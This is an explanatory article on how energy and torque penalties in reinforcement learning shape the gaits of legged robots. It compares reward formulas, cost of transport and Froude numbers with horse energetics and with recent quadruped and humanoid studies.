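# Energy and actuation penalties in robot learning and the behavior they produce

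## How a robot learns to move under a cost on effort

Engineers who train robots by trial and error usually penalize effort. The training program awards points for the task, such as walking at a commanded speed, and subtracts a little for the torque (turning force) at each joint or the energy the motors use. An effort penalty is any such deduction, whether the program measures effort as torque, mechanical power or electrical power. One reason for the penalty is to save battery. According to *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025), a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized commercial robot with four legs, walks for one to four hours on a charge and then needs one or two hours to recharge. Another reason is that violent motion wears out the motors. The penalty also changes which movements the robot learns.

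### The training loop

Robots learn to move under an effort penalty through reinforcement learning. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg and has twelve motors, three per leg. A hundred times a second, the program collects the *state*, which here is thirty numbers giving the angle and speed of each of the twelve joints, the roll and pitch of the body, and whether each foot touches the ground. The *policy*, a small neural network, takes the state and its own previous output and produces an *action*, twelve numbers that set target positions for the joints. A simulator computes the body's motion over the next hundredth of a second, and a formula turns the result into one number, the *reward*. Then the cycle repeats. An *episode* lasts at most 1,000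 steps, or ten seconds, and ends early if the body sinks too low or tips too far. The robot then starts again.

Learning means adjusting the network so that the total reward goes up. The quantity to maximize is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ sits slightly below 1. Fu and colleagues set it to 0.998, so a reward five seconds away still counts for about 37% of its face value.

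Most of this work uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). During training, PPO adds random variation to the policy's actions. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward normally follows from a given state. The next update makes an action more likely in similar states if it did better than the estimate, and less likely if it did worse. PPO also limits how far each update can change the policy. The robot sees no demonstrations of walking and learns only from the reward, which is why a small term for effort can have a large effect on how it moves.

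### Practice in simulation, then the real robot

Fu and colleagues trained for 1.5 billion time steps. At 100 steps a second, one physical robot would need about 174 days of continuous running, and it would spend much of that time falling over. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists wear, breakage and the need for someone to pick the robot up as drawbacks of training on hardware. Nearly all current work on walking robots starts in simulation instead.

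A simulator can also run many copies of the robot at once. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a heavier four-legged robot, on a single graphics processor. All the copies share one policy. Each takes 24 time steps, the algorithm updates the policy from the pooled 98,304 time steps, and the copies continue from where they were. After 1,500 such rounds, the simulated robots could climb stairs with 20 cm steps. Together they had accumulated about 34 days of walking in under twenty minutes of computing. The method has changed little since. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) ran 7,500 copies of the Go2 with ten-second episodes, and *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid in that time on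 one graphics card.

Running a policy trained in simulation on a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer. It is the step most likely to go wrong, because no simulator gets friction, motor response and weight exactly right. Engineers usually deal with this by varying the physics during training. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot its own friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings and shoved the robots every ten seconds. The policy then ran on the real ANYmal with no further learning, though they had to limit the commanded speed to 0.6 m/s because the robot's map of the terrain was poor. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) note in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* that a policy that works across a range of robots is an average solution and does not fit any one of them best. The first attempt is usually not enough,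 and Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train, deploy, find out what the simulator got wrong, correct it and train again.

### From target angles to torques

The numbers in the action are usually target angles for the joints. A simple controller converts them into torques by acting like a spring and a damper at each joint (engineers call it a PD controller, for proportional-derivative):

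τ = K_p (q̂ − q) − K_d q̇

Here τ is the torque, q̂ the target angle from the policy, q the measured angle and q̇ the joint's angular speed. K_p is the stiffness of the spring and K_d the strength of the damper; Fu and colleagues used 55 and 0.8. If a knee is still and 0.1 radian (about six degrees) short of its target, the controller applies 0.1 × 55 = 5.5 newton-metres toward it. If the knee is already turning that way at 2 radians per second, the damper subtracts 1.6 newton-metres, leaving 3.9.

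A joint often should not reach its target angle. The controller applies torque only while the joint's actual angle differs from the target, and a standing robot needs constant torque to hold up its weight. The policy therefore learns to set targets beyond the angle where the joint will settle, and the size of the gap determines the torque. Because the robot produces torque without moving, a penalty on torque still applies while it stands, but a penalty on mechanical power, which is torque times joint velocity, is zero.

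Policies usually output position targets instead of torques, mainly because position targets make exploration easier, according to Frey and colleagues. Random variation around a standing pose makes the robot wobble, whereas random torques tend to make it fall. Splitting the work between a policy and a motor controller also suits the hardware, since the motor controller can run at 200 to 1,000 cycles a second while the policy runs at 50 to 200. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) lists a soft spring (low K_p), which lets the joints give way on contact, among the choices that narrow the gap between simulation and hardware. All seven robots in *Bridging the Gap* (2026), from small quadrupeds to a humanoid with 37 controlled joints, take position targets. One exception is *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2022), which replaces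 the separate policy and motor controller with one network that runs fast enough to set the torques itself.

### The reward: task minus weighted effort

In its simplest form the reward at each step is

r = r_task − λc

where r_task measures how well the robot does the task, c is the effort cost for that step, and λ (lambda) is a positive number, the weight. For a walking robot r_task mostly measures how closely the actual speed matches the commanded one. The weight works as an exchange rate: it fixes how much task reward one unit of effort is worth.

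In Fu and colleagues' reward, the task term subtracts 20 points for each metre per second of speed error, with smaller penalties for drifting sideways or turning. A constant bonus for staying upright keeps the robot from learning to fall early to end the penalties. The weight on power is 0.04. At a trot of 0.97 m/s, the simulated robot used about 41 joules per metre, or 40 watts, so its power penalty was 1.6 points per step. Slowing down by 0.1 m/s would lose 2 points for missing the commanded speed and save about 4 watts, worth only 0.16 points. The policy therefore keeps its speed, and any energy saving has to come from how the legs move.

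A heavier weight λ on the energy penalty can outweigh the reward for moving fast. Peri and colleagues trained a simulated dog to run. With λ at 0.01, it scored about as well as it did with no penalty. With λ at 0.1, it crawled, though the same value worked well when the dog only had to walk. Since no one value suits every robot and task, engineers tune the weight by hand or use methods without a fixed weight.

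The timing of the penalty also matters, because an untrained robot can minimize effort by standing still. Fu and colleagues' robot did this around the 500th round of training, before it began to walk. Kordos and colleagues raise λ gradually from zero over the first 12,000 rounds. Similarly, Seo and colleagues increase all their penalties as the simulated robots stay up for longer.

Reward formulas used in practice have more than two terms, each with its own weight. Rudin and colleagues used nine terms. Seo and colleagues deliberately used fewer than ten, and report that many humanoid set-ups use more than twenty.

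### How programs count effort

Most of the effort penalties engineers use follow one of four formulas. Each is a sum over all the joints j, where τⱼ is the torque at a joint, q̇ⱼ is its speed and aⱼ is the part of the action that controls it.

- Squared torque, Σ τⱼ²: discourages strong turning forces, above all short peaks, even in a joint that does not move.
- Absolute torque, Σ |τⱼ|: discourages turning force in proportion to its size, again with or without movement.
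- Absolute mechanical power, Σ |τⱼq̇ⱼ|: discourages moving a joint fast and forcefully at once, and leaves a motionless joint free of charge.
- Change in action, Σ (aⱼ now − aⱼ one step before)²: discourages jerky commands.

The formulas can rank the same movements quite differently, as three cases for a single joint show (the figures are only for illustration).

| What the joint does | Squared torque | Absolute torque | Absolute mechanical power |
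|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 10 N·m without moving | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Pushes with 10 N·m while turning at 5 rad/s | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Swings with 2 N·m at 25 rad/s | 4 | 2 | 50 |

A torque penalty encourages a robot to stand with straight legs, so that its frame carries the load. A penalty on mechanical power doesn't discourage holding a crouch, because mechanical power is zero when the joints are still. A penalty on squared torque also favors spreading the load across joints. One joint at 20 N·m receives the same penalty as two joints at 10 N·m under the absolute formula, but twice as much under the squared one.

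Peri and colleagues penalize absolute torque because motor current is proportional to torque, and a motor that exerts torque without turning still drains the battery. Kordos and colleagues penalize absolute mechanical power. Fu and colleagues also penalize mechanical power but omit the absolute value, so a braking joint reduces the penalty. Whether this signed power or motor heat is closer to what the battery supplies is a separate question.

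The penalty on change in action differs from the others because a policy can push hard and steadily without incurring it. It appears alongside the torque penalties because abrupt changes in the targets cause abrupt changes in torque. Without such penalties, training can settle on bang-bang control, in which the commands flip between one extreme and the other. The 2024 review of learned locomotion considers transfer to hardware hopeless in that case. Rudin and colleagues penalized both squared torque and the rate at which the joint targets change. *Bridge the Gap* (2025) uses the same two penalties, and *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) also combines a torque penalty with one on the difference between successive actions.

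The penalty weights in these papers look very small, and they mean little outside their own set-up. Rudin and colleagues multiply squared torque by 0.00002. If each of ANYmal's twelve joints applies 20 N·m, the squares add up to 4,800 and the penalty is about 0.1, compared with a reward of at most 1 for matching the commanded forward and sideways speed. They had to lower the torque penalty when they moved to the much lighter A1.

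### Cost of transport

Joules per metre are no good for comparing a 12 kg robot with a horse. The usual yardstick is cost of transport, the energy used divided by weight times distance:

COT = E / (Mgd)

with E the energy, M the mass, g the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and d the distance. Dividing the top and bottom by time gives the equivalent form P/(Mgv), with P the power and v the speed; *Recent Advances in Bipedal Walking Robots* sets out both. The units cancel. A 12 kg robot weighs 12 × 9.81 = 118 newtons, so if it uses 40 joules to travel one metre its cost of transport is 40/118, or about 0.34. In other words, the energy it spends on each metre forward would lift it 34 cm.

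Cost of transport depends on what E includes. Kordos and colleagues add up the absolute mechanical work at the joints, while *A Quadruped Robot Exhibiting Spontaneous Gait Transitions* multiplies the measured motor current by the supply voltage, which also includes the energy the motors lose as heat. Figures calculated in these two ways are therefore hard to compare. Cost of transport is also measured per unit of distance, while the effort penalties above accrue per unit of time. A robot standing still incurs a very small penalty per second, but its cost of transport is infinite.

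### Gaits and the Froude number

A gait is a repeating pattern of footfalls. Each foot alternates between stance, when it is on the ground, and swing, when it moves to its next position. A foot's duty factor is the share of the full cycle (the stride) that it spends on the ground. Lee and Harris (2018), in *Linking Gait Dynamics to Mechanical Cost of Legged Locomotion*, describe the gaits of four-legged animals by the order and timing of footfalls.

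In a *walk* the feet land one at a time, about a quarter of a stride apart, usually in the order hind foot, forefoot on the same side, other hind foot, other forefoot. In a *trot* each forefoot moves together with the diagonally opposite hind foot. In a *bound* the two forefeet land together, and so do the two hind feet. In a *gallop* the left and right feet of each pair land about 10 to 35% of a stride apart, and at some point all four feet are off the ground. Animals generally walk at low speeds, trot at medium speeds, and bound or gallop at high speeds. *Minimalist analogue robot discovers animal-like walking gaits* explains that a trot has moments with no foot on the ground if each foot is down for less than half the stride.

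Papers on robots use gait names loosely. At high speed, Fu and colleagues' robot settled into a gait they call a bounce, in which all four feet land at about the same time. Lee and Harris call a similar gait a pronk, but Fu and colleagues treat theirs as the counterpart of a gallop.

What counts as a low or a high speed depends on the length of the legs. The Froude number corrects for that:

Fr = v² / (gh)

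where v is the speed and h the height of the hip. The engineer William Froude devised it to compare ships of different sizes. For walking it has a direct physical meaning. During a step the body passes over the planted foot in an arc, like an upside-down pendulum, and something has to pull it downward to keep it on that arc. Gravity is all there is. The Froude number is the pull that the arc requires divided by the pull that gravity supplies, so above 1 the body takes off and walking becomes impossible. For an average person that happens at about 10 km/h, according to *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity*.

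Animals of similar shape but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. Fu and colleagues' real robot, with hips about 27 cm high judging by their figures, walked at 0.40 m/s (Froude number 0.06), trotted at 0.91 m/s (0.32) and bounced at 1.71 m/s (1.11). An animal with hips five times as high, moving at about 2 m/s, would have the same Froude number as the trotting robot.

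### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about what makes learned movement look natural. Fu and colleagues hold that minimizing energy plays a key role, and that a robot that has to reach a given speed with little energy will develop animal gaits without anyone prescribing them. Kordos and colleagues likewise argue that training can work without gait priors, which are reward terms that specify features of the gait, such as how long each foot stays in the air. Much of the field still uses such terms. Rudin and colleagues added a reward for longer steps because the result was more pleasing to look at, and *Isaac Sim-to-Real* gives the heaviest weight to a term specifying which feet should move together. Other researchers have the robot imitate recorded motion, or attribute natural movement to balance and the build of the body.

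Another argument for penalizing effort is safety. Peri and colleagues note that high-energy behavior can endanger a robot and its surroundings, for instance by wearing out actuators or making contact with the ground unstable. One might infer that an agent penalized for effort will do less harm in general, since drastic actions tend to be strenuous. But it is disputed whether the penalty makes an agent safer in this broader sense or only teaches it to do the same things with less effort.

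## The view that minimizing energy is enough to produce natural gaits

Animals spend a large share of their energy on moving, so Fu and colleagues expect natural selection to have favored ways of moving that use less. If walking, trotting and galloping are the gaits that use the least energy at different speeds for a four-legged body, a robot of similar build should arrive at them too, provided its training requires it to keep a set speed and penalizes energy use.

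### Horses change gait close to the cheapest speed for doing so

In 1981 the physiologists Donald Hoyt and Richard Taylor measured how much energy horses use at different speeds. *Force Development During Sustained Locomotion* (Taylor, 1985) reports that each gait has one speed at which a horse uses the least energy per metre. Horses moving over the ground choose speeds near these. The minimum energy per metre is the same for the walk, the trot and the gallop, so by changing gait a horse can travel at three quite different speeds for the same energy per metre.

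Researchers can compare the energy used by two gaits at the same speed when an animal keeps trotting, for example, past the speed at which it would normally gallop. Metabolic rate rises with speed along a different curve in each gait. Trotting uses less energy below the speed where the curves cross, and galloping uses less above it. Hoyt and Taylor concluded that ponies change gait at this speed to save energy, but they had not measured the speed of the change very carefully. Ten years later, Farley and Taylor found that ponies began to gallop at speeds where trotting still used less energy. Ponies carrying a load switched at even lower speeds, which suggested that the force on muscles and bones triggers the change.

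Wickler, Hoyt and colleagues (2003) returned to this question in *The energetics of the trot gallop transition*, using seven horses on a treadmill. They changed the speed in steps of 0.25 m/s and noted the gait, then trained the horses to trot and gallop outside their usual speed ranges and measured their oxygen consumption. On the level, the fastest speed at which the horses trotted steadily for a minute averaged 5.09 m/s, and trotting and galloping used equal amounts of oxygen at 5.11 m/s. Up a 10% slope, the two speeds were 4.44 and 4.43 m/s. The slope is the better test because the researchers did not expect higher forces on the legs uphill. If force triggered the change, the horses should have switched at the same speed as on the level. They switched at a lower speed, and the speed at which the two gaits used equal oxygen fell by about the same amount.

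Oxygen data came from only five horses, and for one of them the curves did not cross on the slope. The horses also had no single switching speed and went back and forth between the two gaits at speeds from about 5.1 to 5.7 m/s.

Energy here means metabolic energy, the fuel the animal burns. Robot training usually penalizes mechanical power instead, and in animals the two can differ greatly. Taylor compared them in animals at the speed where they change from trot to gallop. A 10-gram animal burns 32 times as much power as its muscles deliver in mechanical work. A 100-kilogram animal burns only 0.59 times as much as its muscles deliver, which is possible because its tendons store energy at each landing and return it at the next push. Taylor concluded that metabolic energy use depends on how fast the muscles build up force, and proposed that animals change gait to lower the peak stress in their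 muscles. When a dog went from a fast trot to a slow gallop, the peak force of its feet on the ground fell from 2.5 to 1.5 times its body weight.

Usherwood, who studies animal movement at the Royal Veterinary College, finds the trot puzzling because the feet land in near-simultaneous pairs, which seems to require mechanical work that an animal could easily avoid by spacing out its footfalls. So the horses are good evidence that animals move economically, but weaker evidence that penalizing mechanical power would lead a robot to the same gaits.

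### A point mass on two legs

Experiments on animals cover only gaits that animals will perform. To show that walking and running use the least energy, researchers would have to compare them with every unusual alternative, and a person would need long practice before most of those could be measured fairly. Srinivasan and Ruina (2006) instead made the comparison with a mathematical model in *Computer optimization of a minimal biped model discovers walking and running*.

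Their walker is a single point of mass on two weightless legs that lengthen and shorten like telescopes. It has no springs, and only one foot touches the ground at a time. A computer varies how hard the leg pushes at each instant of a step, keeps only motions that repeat from one step to the next, and looks for the lowest value of

C = W / (mgd)

where W is the work the leg does in one step, m the mass and d the length of the step. This is the cost of transport with mechanical work in place of total energy.

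Minimizing C without further conditions gives absurd answers. Longer legs always lower C, until the walker rolls like a giant wheel with many spokes. Shorter steps also always lower C, and if the speed can fall, standing on one leg minimizes C. Srinivasan and Ruina therefore fixed the maximum leg length, the step length and the speed. Robot training needs a similar condition, so the reward for keeping to a commanded speed matters as much as the energy penalty.

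With those quantities fixed, the solution at low speed was an ordinary walk, in which the body swings over a straight leg like an upside-down pendulum. At high speed it was a run, in which the body flies in arcs and bounces off the ground. At intermediate speeds it was a mixture called pendular running. Each search began from several different starting points, all of which led to the same solution.

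A leg does work only when it pushes while changing length, so it does none in the pendulum phase of walking, when its length stays constant, or in the flight phase of running, when it does not push. All the work happens in a short push between one arc and the next. For short steps, the energy this push takes grows with the square of the angle through which the body's path has to bend. That angle is large in slow running, because the body comes down steeply, but at high speed it is smaller in running than in walking, because the arc of a run is flatter.

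The model gives formulas for this:

- walking: C = D·V₁² / (8 − 2D²)
- running: C = D / (8V²)
- gliding along at constant height: C = D / (8√(1 − D²))

D is the step length divided by the leg length l, and V is the speed divided by √(gl), so V² is the Froude number. V₁ is the speed just before the push-off, scaled the same way. For steps half a leg long at V = 0.5, the work is about 0.02 for walking, 0.07 for gliding and 0.25 for running, so running takes about twelve times the work of walking.

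People change from walking to running at about V = 0.65, close to the speed at which walking stops being the gait that uses the least energy in the model. For someone whose maximum walking speed is 10 km/h, that is 6.5 km/h.

The model has no adjustable constants, and it predicts walking and running, the two gaits people use. It also predicts pendular running, which people rarely use. Srinivasan and Ruina list what they left out, including the effort of swinging the leg, tendons and realistic muscles, and say they do not know which omission accounts for the error. A two-legged model also cannot explain why a horse trots.

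### A walk, a trot and a bounce on the A1

Fu and colleagues applied the idea to a real four-legged robot, the A1. They first checked whether its energy curves resemble a horse's, using model predictive control to drive a simulated A1 through a walk, a trot and a bounce with footfalls fixed in advance. This conventional method uses a simplified model of the body to look a short time ahead and calculate how hard the feet should push. Each gait used less energy than the other two in its own range of speeds, much as in Hoyt and Taylor's horses.

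Next they trained policies without prescribing any footfalls. The reward at each step has three terms:

r = r_forward + 0.04 · r_energy + r_alive

- r_forward = −20·|v − v*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning speed)²
- r_energy = −Σ τⱼq̇ⱼ, minus the total mechanical power of the twelve motors
- r_alive = 20·v*

Here v is the forward speed and v* the target. The last term is the bonus for staying upright. A robot that stands still loses 20·v* for missing the target and gains 20·v* for not falling, so the two cancel. Any forward speed up to the target then raises the reward, and the energy deduction is fairly small. At a target of 0.9 m/s, a robot that keeps to its speed gets 18 points per step and loses about 1.6 for power.

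Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, using the same reward weights for all three. They trained on slightly bumpy ground instead of rewarding the robot for lifting its feet, because a perfectly flat floor produced tilted, unstable gaits. At 0.375 m/s the robot walked with the footfall order that most four-legged animals use. At 0.9 m/s it trotted, and at 1.5 m/s it bounced, spending about half of each cycle in the air.

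The policies ran on the physical A1 without further training, and the pressure sensors in its feet recorded the same patterns. The robot could still walk and trot while carrying two half-litre water bottles, twice the heaviest load in training. When trained with the same reward but on rougher ground and with more varied physics, it crossed rocks and loose planks with irregular steps. Fu and colleagues see this as support for their view, because animals outside the laboratory also move in irregular bouts of steps.

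The learned gaits were cheaper than those of the conventional controller at nearly the same speeds:

| Gait | Target speed | Learned policy | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.375 m/s | 30.7 J per metre | 87.0 J per metre |
| Trot | 0.9 m/s | 41.2 J per metre | 77.2 J per metre |
| Bounce | 1.5 m/s | 90.7 J per metre | 93.9 J per metre |

These figures come from simulation. The conventional controller swings the legs along a preset path that nobody had optimized for energy, so the comparison shows that the learned gaits are economical by ordinary standards, but not whether they use the least energy possible. The advantage is only 3% for the bounce. The bounce also uses three times as much energy per metre as the walk, whereas a horse's gaits all use the same energy per metre at their most economical speeds. This may be because the A1 has no tendons to return energy at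 each landing, though 1.5 m/s may also not be the most economical speed for a bounce.

Fu and colleagues then compared the real robot's Froude numbers with those at which animals change gait:

| Gait | A1 | Sheep | Horses | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Trot | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Bounce (in animals, canter or gallop) | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.70 | 1.73 |

The match with sheep is striking but easy to overinterpret, because the researchers chose the speeds. The size-adjusted figure for the bounce is 1.11 because the real robot overshot its 1.5 m/s target and ran at 1.71 m/s; at the target speed, the figure would have been about 0.85. The table does show that the robot walked, trotted and left the ground at speeds where a sheep, allowing for size, does something similar.

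The robot galloped for the first few seconds of a fast run and then changed to bouncing. A training rule may have contributed to this. An episode ended whenever the body pitched more than 0.2 radian (about 11 degrees), and a gait that rocks the body forward and back is more likely to exceed that limit than one that keeps it level.

### One policy for every speed

A useful robot needs one policy that can follow any commanded speed. Fu and colleagues first tried giving the robot random target speeds during training without changing the reward. The robot learned to walk and trot, but it kept trotting at high speeds, where bouncing uses less energy.

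They attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning to move and learning several gaits at the same time. PPO makes this kind of failure likely because it improves a policy through small changes to its existing behavior. A trot learned at 0.9 m/s still works at 1.5 m/s but wastes energy. Switching to a bounce requires retiming all four legs, and if the patterns in between are worse than either gait, every small change in that direction lowers the reward.

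The solution was distillation, which means training one network to copy others. The three single-speed policies served as experts, and the training went as follows:

1. The commanded speed enters the new policy as three numbers, one for each expert. The trot speed is (0, 1, 0) and the bounce speed (0, 0, 1), while 1.2 m/s, halfway between them, is (0, 0.5, 0.5).
2. At the three expert speeds, the program penalizes the new policy for any difference between its actions and the expert's.
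3. At random speeds from 0.375 to 1.5 m/s, the policy learns from the ordinary reward, with no expert to copy.
4. The weight on copying falls steadily to zero over the first 2,500 rounds. Another 2,500 rounds follow with the reward alone.

The finished policy changed gait smoothly on the real robot as the commanded speed changed. The last step matters most for the argument because, for half of the training, only the reward maintained the gaits. The reward was evidently enough to keep them, although it had not been enough to find them in a single run.

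The movement that uses the least energy at each speed may well be a natural gait, even if a learning program with an energy penalty fails to find it. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*. When they trained a robot to choose its gait and control its legs at once, it typically settled on a single gait. They also trained a policy that could coordinate the legs in any way, and in most conditions it did worse than the best of eleven gaits they imposed.

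### Dividing the energy by the distance

In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) attributed the problem to the reward formula instead, and in one training run produced a single policy that changes gait.

Power is energy per metre multiplied by speed, so a robot that moves twice as fast uses twice the power even if it uses the same energy per metre. By Fu and colleagues' figures, the walk takes about 11 watts, the trot 40 and the bounce 130. With a fixed weight of 0.04, the penalties are 0.4, 1.6 and 5.2 points per step. The bounce is penalized about twelve times as much as the walk, although it uses only three times the energy per metre. A weight large enough to make the slow walk efficient can therefore reduce a fast robot to a crawl, as it did with Peri and colleagues' simulated dog, while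 a weight small enough for running has almost no influence on the walk. Liang and colleagues found that any one weight worked only in a narrow range of speeds, and they think this is why Fu and colleagues had to train each speed separately.

Their energy reward divides power by speed:

R_energy = exp( −P / (1000·|v| + 500·|ω|) )

P is the sum of the absolute mechanical power at the joints, v is the forward speed and ω is the turning speed. Including ω makes turning on the spot count as travel. When the robot goes straight, P/v is the energy used per metre, in joules. A robot using 100 watts at 1 m/s and one using 200 watts at 2 m/s both score exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. The reward no longer penalizes the faster robot for its speed, and the pressure to choose an energy-efficient gait is about equally strong at every speed.

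Early in training the robot thrashes about and hardly moves forward. At 200 watts and 0.05 m/s it uses 4,000 joules per metre, and subtracting that number from the reward would outweigh every other term. Earlier researchers tried subtracting the cost of transport directly and could not get stable policies. The exponential turns the same 4,000 joules per metre into a score of about 0.02, and the score cannot fall below zero however much energy the robot wastes. The rewards for matching the commanded speed and turning rate have the same form, so the energy and speed scores both lie between 0 and 1, and a weight of 1 on energy is a sensible starting point. That weight worked in all the paper's experiments.

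Liang and colleagues tested the policy on a real Unitree Go1, another dog-sized robot, as the commanded speed rose from 0 to 2.5 m/s. Up to about 0.4 m/s, the robot set its feet down one at a time. From there to 1.1 m/s, it moved its legs in diagonal pairs, with moments when all four feet were on the ground. It trotted at higher speeds, and above about 1.7 m/s all four feet were briefly in the air at once. In simulation without the energy term, the robot bounced at every speed. With the same constants, a simulated ANYmal, a much heavier robot, also changed from walking to trotting, and its cost of transport fell.

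The energy weight still matters to some extent. At 0.5 it made little difference to energy use, and at 1.5 the robot stopped moving when commanded to go faster than 1.9 m/s. Liang and colleagues write that energy alone is usually insufficient to produce proper behavior, so they also penalized collisions, jerky commands and a tilted body, but they included no term for the gait.

At about 1.5 m/s the A1 bounced and the Go1 trotted, although both had trained to save energy. If the Go1's hips are about as high as the A1's, it was still trotting at a Froude number of 2, where sheep, horses and dogs have all switched to a canter or gallop. The two robots' gaits may differ because Fu and colleagues subtract braking power from the penalty, while Liang and colleagues penalize pushing and braking alike. Subtracting braking power treats energy absorbed on landing as if a perfect spring had returned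 it, so bouncing appears to use less energy than it does. It is also possible that one of the policies had not reached the gait that uses the least energy.

### Results from 2026 and from other bodies

Several newer experiments agree with Fu and colleagues' results. Kordos and colleagues trained a Go2 to cross rough ground without gait priors. The robot bounded when trained without an energy penalty. Adding the penalty changed the gait to a trot and cut the cost of transport by 76%, and the robot still crossed the terrain. Kordos and colleagues describe the penalty as selecting among gaits that already work, a weaker claim than that minimizing energy creates the gait.

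Bellegarda and Ijspeert tested the choice of gait more directly, with a robot that can perform eleven gaits on command. They trained a second, smaller policy to pick among the eleven and rewarded it only for low power. It picked the usual walk of four-legged animals on fairly flat ground at low speed. It switched to bounding gaits at gaps and high steps, and used them more as speed rose. Policies trained instead to keep the body steady or the joints smooth never picked the walk.

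In their results, the trot used the least energy in only about a quarter of the combinations of terrain and speed. On the easiest ground, walks and two less familiar gaits, the amble (a quick four-beat gait) and the pace (in which the legs on one side move together), generally used less energy. The trot was best at keeping the body from rocking. Robots trained without a prescribed gait nearly always trot, and these results suggest the reason may be that a trot is steady and easy to find. Each of the eleven gaits was best for some combination of terrain, speed and measure (energy, steadiness or smoothness).

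Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, trained BRUCE, a 70 cm, 4.8 kg humanoid, with a limit on the energy it could use. On the real robot at about 0.12 m/s, the motors averaged 1.7 watts, compared with 3.9 watts for a policy trained with an ordinary energy penalty and 9.1 watts for a conventional controller. The energy-limited robot walked with straighter knees, stepped more lightly and bobbed up and down less, none of which the researchers had asked for. It did not learn to roll from heel to toe as people do, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the robot's design and the extra lift the swinging leg would need.

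The experiment is good evidence that saving energy improves the style of a walk. It cannot show that saving energy produces the walk, because the reward also specified when each foot should be on the ground and how high it should lift. A further constraint required the robot's left and right movements to mirror each other, and without it the robot walked unnaturally.

Supporters of the energy view also argue against the main alternative, copying recorded human or animal motion, because a movement that takes little energy for one body may take a lot for another. Fu and colleagues make this point about animal recordings, and Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GaitSpan*, make it about humanoids, whose proportions and actuation differ from ours. But GaitSpan does not rely on energy alone to get a humanoid from walking to jogging and running. It adds a reward modelled on a weight bouncing on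 a spring.

The closest test on a human body was done in simulation. In *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023) trained four models of the human body with between 18 and 90 muscles. The reward favored walking at 1.2 m/s and penalized muscle effort and pain, and the training used no recordings of people. All four models learned a recognizable human walk. In the best policies, the movement stayed within the normal human range for 67% and 73% of the walking cycle in the two simpler models, and for 50% and 43% in the two complex ones. However, the researchers had used human data to set the reward's weights, so the result depends partly on that data.

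The pain term was necessary because, without it, a model could save muscle effort by bending its knee backward until the joint locked and then standing on the locked leg. Schumacher and colleagues also tried rewards based on metabolic energy and on cost of transport. Some of these kept muscle activity low but produced movement that was further from the human recordings. They suspect that minimizing energy is not enough to produce a human-like walk when the learning method is as flexible as reinforcement learning.

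## The view that gaits come from balance, imitation and body design

Many researchers accept that natural gaits tend to use little energy but doubt that saving energy produces them. A horse might change gait to protect its legs or avoid a fall, and save energy as a side effect. A robot might move like an animal because it was trained to imitate one, or because legs of its length and weight swing that way with little help from the motors.

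### Force on the legs

Farley and Taylor (1991), in *A mechanical trigger for the trot-gallop transition in horses*, proposed that horses start to gallop to limit the peak force on their muscles, tendons and bones. Their ponies switched to a gallop at a speed where trotting still used less energy. The switch reduced the peak forces and presumably the risk of injury. When the ponies carried a load, they switched at a lower speed but at the same force, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

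The energy account also has to explain how a horse would know that it could save energy by changing gait. Granatosky and colleagues (2018), in *Interstride variability triggers gait transitions in mammals and birds*, point out that it is unclear what bodily signal would tell an animal this. Even in the laboratory, Wickler and colleagues had each horse hold a gait for three minutes to get one reading of its oxygen use for *The energetics of the trot gallop transition*. But a horse presumably feels the force on its legs at every step.

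Wickler and colleagues dispute Farley and Taylor's measurement. Farley and Taylor took the switching speed to be the lowest speed at which a horse gallops steadily. In Wickler's horses, that speed was about 0.63 m/s above the speed at which trotting and galloping used equal oxygen. Galloping therefore already used less oxygen than trotting at that speed, whereas Farley and Taylor had found that it used more. The Wickler group's test on a slope also counts against the idea that force triggers the switch.

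Saving energy could still explain why horses change gait even if they can't feel how much they use. Natural selection or years of practice could tie the change to something a horse does feel, such as force, at roughly the speed where changing saves energy. Trained robots work in a similar way. The energy penalty applies only during training, and the finished policy changes gait without any measurement of its energy use.

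### Staying on its feet

Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024), in *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, argue that avoiding falls could be the main reason for changing gait. They call a state viable if the robot can still avoid a fall with the right actions. Viability covers more than steadiness, since a robot with a perfectly regular stride may be about to step into a hole.

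Their simulated A1 had an oscillator for each leg that set the rhythm of its steps, and the policy adjusted how fast and how far each leg swung. On flat ground, links between the oscillators held the legs to a walk or a trot, and the researchers trained a separate policy for each gait. An earlier version of the study, *DeepTransition* (2023), gives the training speeds as 0.3 to 1.0 m/s for the walk and 0.9 to 2.1 m/s for the trot.

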